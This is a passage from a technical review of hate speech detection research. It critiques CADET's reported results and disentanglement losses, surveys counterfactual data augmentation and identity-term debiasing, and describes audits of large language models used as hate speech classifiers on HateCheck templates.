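3. For each merged code, an adversary, which is another small network, learns to predict the context code from it. Training adjusts the rest of CADET in the opposite direction, so that the prediction fails. The merged codes should then contain nothing about context.
4. Separate classifiers predict the hate label from the motive code, the target from the target code and the style from the style code.
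5. An orthogonality loss discourages overlap between codes. CADET projects each code into a common space and penalises the squared cosine of the angle between each pair of projections. The penalty is 0 when they are at right angles.
6. A BART decoder rebuilds the post from all four codes.
7. CADET flips the style code from explicit to implicit, or the reverse, and leaves the others alone. A counterfactual loss penalises any change in the predicted hate label.
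8. A cycle loss decodes the flipped version, encodes it again, flips the style back and checks that the original post returns.

Training on all these losses at once was difficult, so Zhao and colleagues phased in most of the extra ones over the first several passes through the data.

### From explicit to implicit hate, and back

Zhao and colleagues used four datasets: IsHate, with posts from several platforms; the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), with tweets from extremist groups; AbuseEval, also from Twitter; and DynaHate, with posts that people wrote to fool a classifier. They split each dataset into an explicit and an implicit part, trained on one part and tested on the other.

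After training on explicit posts, CADET averaged an F1 of .815 on implicit ones. Zhao and colleagues report this as 13% above the strongest rival, but the highest rival average in their results is HATE-WATCH's .70, so the gain should be 16%. For training on implicit posts and testing on explicit ones, they give CADET's average as .885, which is correct if it scored .90 on AbuseEval. Their table lists .99 for that test, which would make the average .91.

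These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test posts were hateful. The public description of the data, *Implicit-Explicit Hate Speech Corpus (IE-HSC)* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2026), gives the shares. A program that flagged every post would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the hateful share p, so its F1 for the hateful class would be 2p / (1 + p). The table compares this F1 with the published scores.

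| Test posts | Share hateful | Flagging everything | RoBERTa | HATE-WATCH | CADET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate, implicit | 67.4% | .81 | .82 | .94 | .96 |
| IHC, implicit | 35.5% | .52 | .53 | .63 | .79 |
| AbuseEval, implicit | 14.0% | .25 | .25 | .59 | .67 |
| DynaHate, implicit | 49.6% | .66 | .78 | .64 | .84 |
| IsHate, explicit | 86.3% | .93 | .64 | .90 | .92 |
| IHC, explicit | 70.8% | .83 | .78 | .60 | .81 |
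| AbuseEval, explicit | 98.1% | .99 | .65 | .70 | .99 |
| DynaHate, explicit | 65.6% | .79 | .90 | .71 | .91 |

On the explicit posts, CADET does no better than flagging every post as hateful in three of the four tests, and on DynaHate it scores one point higher than RoBERTa. Transfer from implicit to explicit hate is therefore no evidence for its design. On the implicit posts, CADET does much better than flagging every post on all four datasets, so any evidence for its design has to come from transfer from explicit to implicit hate.

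On the implicit posts of IsHate, IHC and AbuseEval, but not DynaHate, RoBERTa scores about the same as a classifier that flags everything. Imbalanced training data may explain this. Of AbuseEval's 2,353 explicit training posts, 98.8% are hateful and about 28 are harmless. After training on them, RoBERTa flagged essentially every implicit post. CADET's training drew hateful and harmless posts equally often and gave extra weight to errors on the rarer class. Zhao and colleagues say that the rival models used the same data and their recommended settings, but don't mention balancing the classes for them. Some of CADET's lead over RoBERTa may come from this balancing.

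The 13% difference from HATE-WATCH probably compares two different measures. Zhao and colleagues describe all the scores as macro-F1, but RoBERTa's precision of .14, recall of 1.00 and F1 of .25 on AbuseEval can only be scores for the hateful class, and HATE-WATCH's scores can't be. On AbuseEval's explicit posts, HATE-WATCH has a precision of .71 and a recall of .69. If those figures described the hateful class, it would have flagged about 399 hateful posts and 163 harmless ones, but the test set contains only about 11 harmless posts. HATE-WATCH's scores must therefore be averages over both classes, or come from different data.

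### Removing CADET's losses one at a time

Zhao and colleagues also trained CADET without some of its losses. The full model scored .99. Removing only the counterfactual loss lowered the score to .75, the largest drop from any single removal. They take this as proof that flipping the style is vital. But removing seven losses, including the counterfactual one, gave .89, and removing the reconstruction error and the divergence together made no difference. If each loss contributed what they suggest, removing seven should lower the score more than removing one.

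The full model's precision, recall and F1 match those on AbuseEval's explicit posts, which suggests that the experiment used this test set. Precision was .97 or .98 for every version, about what flagging posts at random would give when 98.1% are hateful, while recall ranged from .54 to 1.00. A version that flagged every post would have scored as well as the full model. The experiment therefore shows how many posts each version flagged, but almost nothing about whether it flagged the right ones.

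The counterfactual loss has a more basic problem. Its published form is:

loss = (prediction from the motive code − prediction from the motive code after the flip)²

But the flip changes only the style code and copies the motive code exactly. The two predictions are therefore the same, so the loss is always 0 and can't teach the model anything. The appendices don't give another form, and Zhao and colleagues printed the same equations in a workshop version. The program they ran may differ from the equations. For instance, it may decode the flipped version and derive a new motive code from the resulting text, which would test whether the prediction survives a change of style. If the program followed the equations, removing the loss should have made no difference, and the fall to .75 must have another cause, such as variation between training runs.

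### The rewriting test

The most direct test of CADET's purpose is to change the style of a post and keep its meaning. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets, replacing slurs and open insults with insinuation, stereotype or coded language while keeping the target and the prejudice. They checked the results by hand, kept 375, and used them to test detectors trained only on explicit hate.

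| Detector | Reported F1 | Share of the 375 found, if F1 is for the hateful class |
|---|---|---|
| CADET | .76 | 61% |
| HATE-WATCH | .68 | 52% |
| PEACE | .63 | 46% |
| HateBERT | .56 | 39% |
| HateXplain | .55 | 38% |

The scored posts were all hateful. Zhao and colleagues also had harmless rewrites, which they used to check that models were not simply flagging any reworded text, but they left these out of the scores. With no harmless posts, there can be no false positives, so precision is 1 and F1 depends only on recall:

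F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

The last column of the table reverses this formula. Zhao and colleagues call this score macro-F1 too, but macro-F1 could not exceed .5 if the absent harmless class were scored as zero.

CADET found more of the rewritten posts than its rivals but still missed about four in ten. The test didn't measure how many harmless posts it would flag at the same setting, so a detector that flagged everything would score a perfect 1. No score on this test was reported for the ordinary RoBERTa, which flagged nearly every implicit post on some datasets. Scoring the harmless rewrites as well would have shown how many of them each detector wrongly flagged.

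### Other results on implicit hate

CADET trained on 1,201 explicit posts from IHC and scored .79 on the corpus's implicit ones, which looks remarkably high compared with other teams' results. *HatePrototypes* (Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of .74 for BERT after training on more than 14,000 IHC posts, with most of the hateful ones implicit. The best result in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (Muhamad and Sari, 2026) was .78. The measures and test posts may differ, but CADET's result needs replication because a detector that has seen only explicit hate would not normally match detectors trained on implicit hate.

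Transfer between datasets is usually much worse. When Proskurina and colleagues trained BERT separately on two datasets of mostly explicit hate, it scored .56 and .58 on IHC. Trained on IHC, it scored .51 and .59 on those two datasets. In these tests the annotators, definitions and sources change along with the style, whereas CADET trains and tests on parts of the same dataset.

Proskurina and colleagues improved most transfers without separating any factors. They averaged a trained model's representations of 500 hateful posts from the new dataset, did the same for 500 harmless ones, and gave each test post the label of the closer average. On IHC, this raised the scores only to .57 and .61. But for BERT trained on HateXplain and tested on a set of posts that imply stereotypes, the score rose from .43 to .71. The model's internal weights had not changed, so its representations must already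 have separated hateful from harmless posts much better than its original predictions did. Part of the failure to transfer can thus lie in the final layer, which draws the boundary between the classes in the wrong place even when the representations are good. Unlike CATCH, HATE-WATCH and CADET, the method needs labelled posts from the new dataset, though 50 per class were enough in other experiments.

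Models trained on other datasets still recognised only 40% to 58% of the tweets that IHC classes as incitement. One example, "White Alabama is counting on you", contains no insult or negative word.

For many hateful posts, IHC includes an annotator's statement of what the post implies. Muhamad and Sari trained BERT on IHC to place each post close to its implied statement and further from similar posts with the opposite label. This raised macro-F1 on DynaHate from .533 to .592. Replacing the implied statements with copies of the posts that used synonyms gave only .548, so most of the gain came from the statements.

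*Learn from Failure* (2025) describes another method that doesn't require naming the factors. The method treats an ordinary classifier's mistakes as a sign that a post lacks the usual shortcuts, and trains a new model to form similar representations of posts that have the same label but opposite shortcuts. In tests on several implicit hate datasets, it transferred better than earlier methods.

### Whether a motive code represents motive

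Labeling a code "motive" doesn't guarantee that it represents motive. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that a method given only the data can't distinguish the independent factors that generated it from mixtures of those factors. If the original factors are z₁, z₂ and so on, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors that have the same joint distribution and generate the same data, even though every new factor depends on every old one.

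Take two independent numbers, motive m and style s, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define:

a = (m + s) / √2

b = (m − s) / √2

Like m and s, a and b are independent and follow the same bell curves. A decoder that receives a and b can recover m and s and rebuild the post equally well, so the autoencoder's loss is the same for either pair. Suppose a hateful, explicit post has m = 1 and s = 1, which gives a = 1.41 and b = 0. Rewording the post to make the hate implicit changes s to −1, so a becomes 0 and b becomes 1.41. If the detector uses a as its motive code, the motive seems to have disappeared, although only the style changed.

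Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to produce disentangled codes. The random starting point and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the factors, and no sign that disentangled codes reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks.

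They don't rule out separation in practice, but it requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and they ask researchers to state those assumptions. The hate speech detectors can be defended on these grounds, because they have labels for hate and a causal graph that specifies which code should predict what. Sheth and colleagues cite a longer version of the proof, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), as a reason not to separate the codes without any supervision.

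A code that has to predict the hate label must contain information about hate, but it can contain other information too. If most training posts about race are hateful, a causal code that also records race will predict the label better. Target labels have the same limitation, because they ensure that the target code contains information about the target but don't remove that information from the causal code. Removing it would take another loss, and CATCH has only its weak divergence penalty.

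CADET has more such losses, but they do not ensure that hate is separated from style and target. Its adversaries remove context from the motive code, but not style or target. The orthogonality loss applies to style and target, but codes at right angles can still hold the same information. If a number x records how explicit a post is, a motive code of (x, 0) and a style code of (0, x) are always at right angles, yet x can be read from either. CADET also applies the penalty to learned projections of the codes, so training could bring the projections to right angles without changing the codes. The counterfactual loss was meant to make the prediction independent of style, but it has no effect as printed.

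The graph helps only if the training data vary in the ways it describes. CADET learned from one dataset at a time, without context labels, so it has little basis for telling context from anything else. DynaHate's explicit training posts all have the same style label, so a model trained on them gets no examples of the style it flips to. For the other datasets, the data description lists two style labels that often disagree. One records whether a post came from the explicit or the implicit part of the dataset. The other, which comes from the automatic toxicity scorer Perspective, marks only 17.8% of the test posts in AbuseEval's explicit part as explicit. If CADET learned style from the Perspective label, its style code measures something closer to toxicity.

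Zhao and colleagues present maps of the four codes as evidence that the separation worked. Hateful and harmless posts form distinct groups in the motive code and mix in the others. But only the motive code is trained to predict the hate label, so those groups would form whatever else it contained. The worked examples give more reason for doubt. For a post that calls immigrants insects, CADET assigns its top target category, immigration status, a probability of .015. A top category can have a probability that low only if there are at least 67 categories, and even then the prediction is little better than a guess.

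A better test would train a probe to predict the target or the style from the code that is supposed to exclude it. If the probe succeeds, the separation has failed, though the detector may not use that information. HateCheck's templates would test directly whether it does. Swapping "Muslims" for "women" in an otherwise identical sentence should leave both the causal code and the prediction almost unchanged.

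## Removing shortcuts by editing the training data

Researchers can change the training posts so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label, whereas CATCH and CADET are designed to separate hate from everything else inside the model. If posts that mention Muslims are hateful no more often than other posts, treating the word "Muslims" as a sign of hate does not help a classifier predict the label.

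### Flipping the label with a small edit

To make counterfactually augmented data, people edit each training text just enough to reverse its label, and the classifier trains on both versions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) proposed the method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* and tried it on film reviews. They asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of each review while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The resulting training set had 1,707 original reviews and a revised version of each.

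In the original film reviews, "horror" was one of the strongest signs of a negative opinion. The editors reversed each review's opinion but left "horror" in place because it describes the film's genre. Each review containing the word then appeared once with a positive label and once with a negative one, and a word-counting classifier trained on both versions no longer relied on the word.

BERT also did better on other kinds of text after training on both versions than after training on the same number of unedited reviews. Its accuracy was 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. However, the edits left traces, since a BERT model trained to tell revised reviews from original ones was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

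### Why it should weaken shortcuts

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried to explain the gains with a simple model. A hidden confounder z influences both a causal feature x₁ and a non-causal feature x₂, but only x₁ influences the label y:

x₁ = bz + noise

x₂ = cz + noise

y = ax₁ + noise

A linear regression that sees x₁ exactly gives x₂ no weight. If it sees x₁ only with some error, it starts to use x₂ as well, because x₂ contains information about the true value of x₁. When a, b, c and all the variances in the model equal 1, and the error has variance s², the weights are:

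weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s²)

weight on x₂ = s² / (3 + 2s²)

The weights are 1 and 0 without error, but both are 1/3 when s² = 3. Kaushik and colleagues argue that text classifiers have a similar problem, because they learn an imperfect representation of meaning from a limited number of examples. By this logic, a classifier that often fails to recognise derogation will rely on identity terms instead.

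Editing x₁ breaks its link with the confounder, so x₂ no longer contains information about the label and the regression gives it no weight, however large the error is. The conclusion is the same if the label causes the text, in which case the editor imagines what the same reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that applying this model to real text is speculative.

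They tested one of its predictions by replacing words with random ones. Replacing the words that people considered the reasons for a label lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other words lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. The classifier had evidently used many words that helped only with film reviews. Replacing words selected using the model's attention weights didn't produce this pattern.

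The method isn't always worth the effort. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested it on natural language inference. The edited examples improved performance on new datasets, but no more than a similar number of ordinary examples did, and they sometimes made models less robust to especially difficult cases.

### Results on sexism and hate speech

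Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) tested the method on sentiment, sexism and hate speech in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* They replaced part of the original training data with counterfactuals, keeping the total the same so that any gain could not come from having more examples. For hate speech, half the training posts were counterfactuals. The table gives macro-F1 for BERT.

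| Task | Familiar data: originals only / with counterfactuals | New dataset: originals only / with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | .89 / .85 | .83 / .85 |
| Sexism | .84 / .81 | .56 / .66 |
| Hate speech | .98 / .93 | .63 / .66 |

Training on counterfactuals lowered every score on familiar data and raised every score on new data, as expected from the argument for causal features. The hate speech score rose by only three points on the new dataset, and the classifier still did far worse there than on the familiar one.

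To find out why transfer improved, Sen and colleagues distinguished core features, which express what the task measures, from spurious ones, which merely correlate with it in one dataset. They examined the most heavily weighted words in a simpler classifier, logistic regression, because methods for explaining BERT were less reliable. When trained only on the original examples, the classifier relied on words such as "football" for sexism and "wrong" for hate speech. When trained with counterfactuals, it gave more weight to gendered words for sexism and to slurs against identity groups for hate speech.

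Sen and colleagues counted this as progress because their word lists defined gendered words as core features of sexism. But gendered words are neither necessary nor sufficient for sexism, and the same is true of identity terms and hate speech. A classifier could therefore rank more core features highly while becoming more likely to flag any post about women.

They tested for this in a second study, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022). One test set contained only tweets with identity terms or, for the sexism classifiers, only tweets with gendered words. The other was HateCheck or, for the sexism classifiers, only its cases about women. The table shows the results for BERT.

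| Test | Harmless posts flagged: originals only / with counterfactuals | Hateful or sexist posts missed: originals only / with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% / 43% | 44% / 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% / 37% | 64% / 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% / 8% | 35% / 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% / 49% | 57% / 41% |

Training on counterfactuals increased false positives in three of the four tests. On the tweets, the classifiers also found many more of the hateful or sexist posts, so they became better at distinguishing them from other posts. On HateCheck's cases about women, the share of sexist cases flagged rose by 16 points and the share of harmless cases flagged rose by 17, so the classifier flagged more cases of both kinds without distinguishing them better. Its macro-F1 still rose from .49 to .53, because most of the cases were sexist.

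The exception is hate speech on HateCheck, where false positives fell by two thirds. The errors that disappeared included positive statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues suggest that the type of edit explains this, since 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words. A classifier trained on both hostile and friendly statements about the same group can learn that the wording matters.

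### How an edit can create a shortcut

Other edits changed the target. One editor turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport". Another made a remark about lazy immigrants harmless by replacing "immigrants" with "my brother". Both edits are minimal and reverse the label, but they remove the identity term from the harmless version.

Suppose a dataset has 100 posts that mention Muslims, of which 80 are hateful, and editors rewrite each post so that its label reverses. They always make the 20 harmless posts hateful by adding abuse. To make the 80 hateful posts harmless, they can either rewrite the abuse or replace the word "Muslims".

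| Training data (invented) | Hateful posts with "Muslims" | Harmless posts with "Muslims" | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Editors rewrite the abuse | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Editors replace "Muslims" | 100 | 20 | 83% |

Rewriting the abuse removes the correlation, while replacing the identity term strengthens it. Replacing the term also adds 80 pairs of posts in which only the identity term distinguishes the hateful post from the harmless one. These pairs correctly show that hate speech requires a protected target, but the data contain few posts such as "Muslims are grieving", which would show that the identity term isn't sufficient.

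The sexism data were especially likely to cause this problem. Every edit turned a sexist post into a harmless one, and about 79% of the edits changed a gendered word. In the hate speech data, 23% of the edits changed an identity term. When Sen and colleagues trained separate classifiers on different kinds of edit, the ones trained only on changes to gendered or identity words flagged harmless HateCheck cases most often. For hate speech, mixing these edits with others, such as added negation, reduced false positives without lowering macro-F1.

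Larger edits may also help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and had a language model rewrite film reviews more freely. In some settings, its rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did. But adding more machine-written examples doesn't always help. In *CREST* (2023), machine-written counterfactuals equal to 4% of a set of film reviews gave better results than human ones on every new domain, but performance on new domains began to fall when the share reached 85%.

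### Biased sentence patterns

A shortcut can be a phrase or a sentence structure as well as a word. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, used grammar induction to look for such patterns in nine hate speech datasets. An algorithm learned a grammar from the posts without being given any rules, then used it to divide each post into nested phrases. The researchers then measured which kinds of phrase correlated with the hateful label. In one dataset, 557 of the 576 posts containing a certain kind of phrase were labeled hateful. Phrases of this kind included "Trump is" and "better use to help", neither of which is hateful.

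Some of the patterns they found are relevant to hate, such as hashtags before insults and calls to violence. To pick out the misleading ones, Zhang and colleagues defined relative spuriousness:

relative spuriousness = effect of the pattern in a classifier trained on this dataset − average effect in classifiers trained on each of the nine datasets

A pattern's effect is how much the predicted probability of hate falls when the pattern is absent. If removing "Trump is" lowers the probability by .35 in one classifier but by .05 on average, the pattern's relative spuriousness is .30. Most patterns scored above zero but below .20, the threshold for treating a pattern as a bias. The classifiers therefore made little use of most patterns that correlated with the label.

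This measure treats anything specific to one dataset as spurious, so it would give a low score to a bias that all nine datasets share and a high score to a genuine slur that only one community uses. Identity terms were biased in almost all the datasets, so Zhang and colleagues found them separately, using pointwise mutual information.

Their causal graph contains two confounders. One links identity terms to the text that the language model saw in pretraining, for example because that text mentions some groups more often than others. The other links identity terms to their context in a hate speech dataset. On Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, people of colour usually appear in hateful posts. Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy for each:

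- Multi-task intervention trains one BERT model on all nine datasets at once, with a separate classification head for each.
- Data-specific intervention adds harmless posts written by GPT-3. For an identity term, the prompt asks for non-hateful sentences containing it. For a biased phrase, it asks for a paraphrase without the phrase. Classifiers trained on the different datasets then vote, and the researchers keep only the posts that most classifiers consider harmless.

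The first remedy raised average macro-F1 from .753 to .840. The second raised it to .864, compared with .854 for the best alternative, a general method that hides parts of the input during training. The first remedy's larger gain may have nothing to do with confounders, because training on nine datasets gives the model many more labelled posts. Two of the datasets have identical listed sizes, so some posts may appear in both.

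Zhang and colleagues also built a balanced test set of 150 sentences about five groups. Adding the GPT-3 posts to the training data raised F1 on it from .825 to .885, well above every alternative. But GPT-3 also generated the harmless half of this test set, and the hateful half came from another source. The classifier may have learned that sentences in GPT-3's style are harmless. The vote is also a weakness, because classifiers biased against a group will reject some of the harmless sentences that would do most to correct the bias.

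Language models have since taken on more of this work, including UNMASK's rewrites and PersonaHate's training examples.

### Masking or removing words

Deleting suspicious words from the training data takes less work than rewriting posts. Ramponi and Tonelli trained BERT on data from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, and tested each classifier on all four platforms. They took the 200 words and word fragments that correlated most strongly with hate across platforms, and two annotators sorted them into genuine and spurious signs of hate. The genuine signs were slurs and insults. The spurious ones were either neutral identity terms, such as "muslim", or other words, such as "people" and "country".

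They then either removed the spurious words from the training posts or masked them all with one placeholder. The test posts kept their original wording. Averaged over the 12 transfers to another platform, their scores come to:

| Change to the training data | Macro-F1 | Harmless posts with identity terms flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | .640 | 23.6% |
| Identity terms removed | .626 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | .620 | 11.8% |
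| Other spurious words removed | .639 | 25.6% |
| Other spurious words masked | .639 | 23.2% |

Masking identity terms halved the false positives but lowered macro-F1 in 11 of the 12 transfers. In the other, from Gab to Reddit, macro-F1 rose by one point. The drop varied widely. Between Twitter and Stormfront, macro-F1 fell from .68 to .63 as false positives fell from 40% to 12%. Between Gab and Stormfront, it fell by only one point, while false positives fell from 38% to 13%.

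Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking reduces false positives more than removal because, when a word is removed, neighbouring words can become predictive in its place. Macro-F1 fell overall, which suggests that identity terms helped the classifiers find hate on every platform, plausibly because these terms often name the target.

It is more surprising that dropping words such as "people" didn't improve transfer, because they are the clearest shortcuts on the list. The selection method may explain this. The researchers ranked words by their correlation with hate across all four platforms, which favoured correlations that stay useful when the platform changes. Words that predict hate on only one platform should do more harm to transfer, but this method ranked them lower.

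### Reducing the importance of identity terms

A gentler approach keeps identity terms in the data but discourages the classifier from relying on them by themselves. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, measured a word's importance φ as the average drop in the hate score when the word is hidden, while a language model varies the words around it. They added a penalty to the training loss:

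loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of φ² over the identity terms in the post

Varying the neighbouring words averages out what the word contributes only in a particular context, so the classifier can still learn that "Muslims" combined with a dehumanising phrase is hateful. In the terms used for edits to the input, the penalty aims to lower the word's sufficiency while still allowing it to be necessary.

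Kennedy and colleagues chose 25 identity terms and trained BERT on posts from Gab. They measured F1 for the hateful class on other Gab posts. They also measured accuracy on New York Times articles that contained the terms, assuming that all of these articles were harmless.

| Method | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | .679 | .668 | 77.8% |
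| Identity terms removed | .634 | .601 | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | .695 | .690 | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | .667 | .694 | 90.1% |

Removing the terms made the classifier miss more hate. The stronger penalty corrected as many errors on news articles as removing the terms did, and it kept recall at least as high as ordinary BERT's. When the classifier was trained on Stormfront posts, the stronger penalty raised accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4% and hardly changed F1. Scores varied by several points between training runs, so the small differences in F1 mean little.

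The penalty moved "muslim" down 1,855 places in the ranking of important words, while dehumanising terms such as "infection" and "rotting" rose. But "stayed", which has no obvious connection with hate, also rose 5,606 places. Discouraging one shortcut doesn't ensure that the classifier will rely on causal features instead.

### Why automatic debiasing often fails

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested methods that had worked on other language tasks. They used RoBERTa-large and a Twitter dataset, counting both hateful and abusive tweets as toxic.

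One method trains two classifiers together. The first uses only how often words from a list occur, and the second uses the whole tweet. Since the first already accounts for what the listed words predict, training pushes the second to learn something else, and the researchers keep only the second. Another method filters the data, for example by keeping only the third of the tweets that are hardest for a classifier to learn.

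| Method | F1 for toxic tweets | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged | Harmless tweets with identity terms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | .923 | 65% | 10% |
| Two classifiers, list of swear words | .856 | 44% | 14% |
| Two classifiers, swear words, slurs and identity terms | .869 | 45% | 11% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | .926 | 62% | 6% |
| Easiest third of the tweets | .919 | 60% | 6% |

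Training against swear words reduced false positives on harmless swearing but lowered F1 by almost seven points, because swearing is useful evidence of toxicity. It did not reduce errors on identity terms. Keeping the hardest tweets caused no such drop in F1 on this dataset. But when Ramponi and Tonelli tried a related filter, which keeps the tweets or posts where a classifier's predictions fluctuate most during training, macro-F1 fell in 10 of the 12 transfers between platforms.

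Identity terms correlated more strongly with toxicity in the easiest third of the training data than in the full data, yet the classifier trained on that third flagged fewer harmless tweets containing them. But it was worse overall at classifying tweets with identity terms.

All these methods accept the annotators' labels, which may be biased. Zhou and colleagues tried correcting the labels on tweets in African American English. They used GPT-3 to translate each tweet labeled toxic into the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier rated the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. The researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them.

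After relabelling, the classifier flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%, a larger drop than any of the automatic methods achieved. On a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race, the share flagged fell from 12.6% to 10.6% for African Americans and from 7.2% to 6.9% for white people. F1 fell by less than a point, which may not be a real loss, because the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, since it had probably seen little of the dialect and could add toxicity of its own. They recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect as annotators instead.

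## Audits of large language models as hate speech detectors

A prompted model has no hate speech training set, so editing training posts can't fix it. It can't have learned from such a set that "football" is a sign of sexism, but it may have absorbed similar associations from its pretraining text or from the later training that developers use to make a model avoid offensive output.

Researchers look for these associations through audits. They usually can't see a model's weights or training data, so they send it carefully chosen texts and compare the outputs.

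### One sentence, seven groups

Wang and Song tested whether the group named in a sentence affects a model's label when it shouldn't. They used the 421 HateCheck templates shared by all seven groups, which gave 2,947 sentences. In September 2026, four models labelled these sentences and the rest of HateCheck. The prompt asked for a hate speech label but didn't define hate speech.

For each group g, Wang and Song calculated a within-template excess error:

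excess error = average over templates t of [ e(t, g) − mean of e(t, h) over the other six groups h ]

Here e is 1 if the model labels that version of the template wrongly and 0 if it labels it correctly. Hateful and non-hateful templates get separate averages, so the measure distinguishes missed hate from false alarms. An invented case with four hateful templates shows how it works for women:

| Template | Version about women | Other versions missed | Difference |
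|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | 0 of 6 | 1 |
| 2 | missed | 3 of 6 | .50 |
| 3 | caught | 1 of 6 | −.17 |
| 4 | caught | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.33, which divided by four is 33 percentage points. The model missed half of the sentences about women and a sixth of the others, a gap that must come from the identity term.

The table below gives the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on non-hateful ones.

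| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with mixed verdicts | Excess misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | .966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | .965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| Hy4 Preview | .959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | .953 | 0.9% | 0.6 points |

All four models scored above .95, and the lowest-scoring one treated the groups most equally. Hy4 and DeepSeek missed hateful sentences clearly more often when the target was women than when the same sentences were about other groups, and GLM showed a smaller gap. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for immigrants. The remaining gaps in missed hate could be due to chance.

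Hy4 missed 32 hateful cases about women, including "Women are just so sickening." It often missed both a sentence and a misspelled version of it, which suggests that the errors are systematic rather than random. Röttger and colleagues had found a similar weakness in fine-tuned BERT classifiers, so training on a hate speech dataset can't be the only cause.

Wang and Song audited four models from Chinese developers through an API. They tested only English templates and left Western models to future research. HateCheck has been public for years, and if its sentences were in the models' training data, the accuracy scores may be too high.

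### The reasons the models gave

The prompt also asked for a short reason, and Wang and Song compared the reasons given for different versions of the same template. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you" as hate speech, explaining that it expressed personal dislike of a specific individual. When the same sentence was about trans people, Hy4 called it hate speech and said it expressed aversion to a group.

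Wang and Song used fixed text patterns to look for such wording in all the reasons. They counted a contrast when the reason for the missed sentence described it as personal or as not targeting a group, while a reason for another version mentioned protected status. Hy4 showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women but caught others. DeepSeek showed it in 9 of 16 such templates and GLM in 4 of 6.

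These reasons may not be what produced the labels. Wang and Song cite research showing that models' explanations often differ from the computation behind their answers, and treat the reasons only as stated criteria. Their prompt listed the label before the reason, so the models probably wrote the reason to fit a label they had already given. A reason for "non-hateful" must also deny something that a reason for "hateful" asserts, so some of the contrast between the two sets of reasons follows from the labels themselves.

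The personal reading is plausible for some sentences but can't be the whole explanation. "I really am just going to murder that woman" could be a threat against one person for any motive, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone. "That trans person" draws more attention to the characteristic, so a reader might be quicker to suspect hatred of the group. HateCheck labels both versions hateful. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can't be about one individual.

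### Adding a definition

If the excess for women arises because the models don't count women as a protected group, a definition of hate speech should reduce it. Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition in the prompt, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and hardly changed for GLM. Neither drop was statistically significant, though the data are consistent with a reduction of about four points.

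The definition had a clearer effect on the results for immigrants. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 cases that it had caught without the definition, and its stated reason was that the definition didn't include immigrants. This reason has better support than the ones it gave about women, because adding the definition changed the labels as we would expect if the reason were accurate.

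It's also debatable whether those 13 labels are errors. HateCheck treats immigrants as a protected group, but someone reading its definition literally could reasonably exclude them.

### Harmless posts and reclaimed slurs

The models' false alarm rates also differed between groups, but most of these gaps shrank towards zero on the HateCheck templates that all seven groups share. GLM flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on cases about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the shared templates, GLM's excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with a confidence interval whose lower bound was 0.2.

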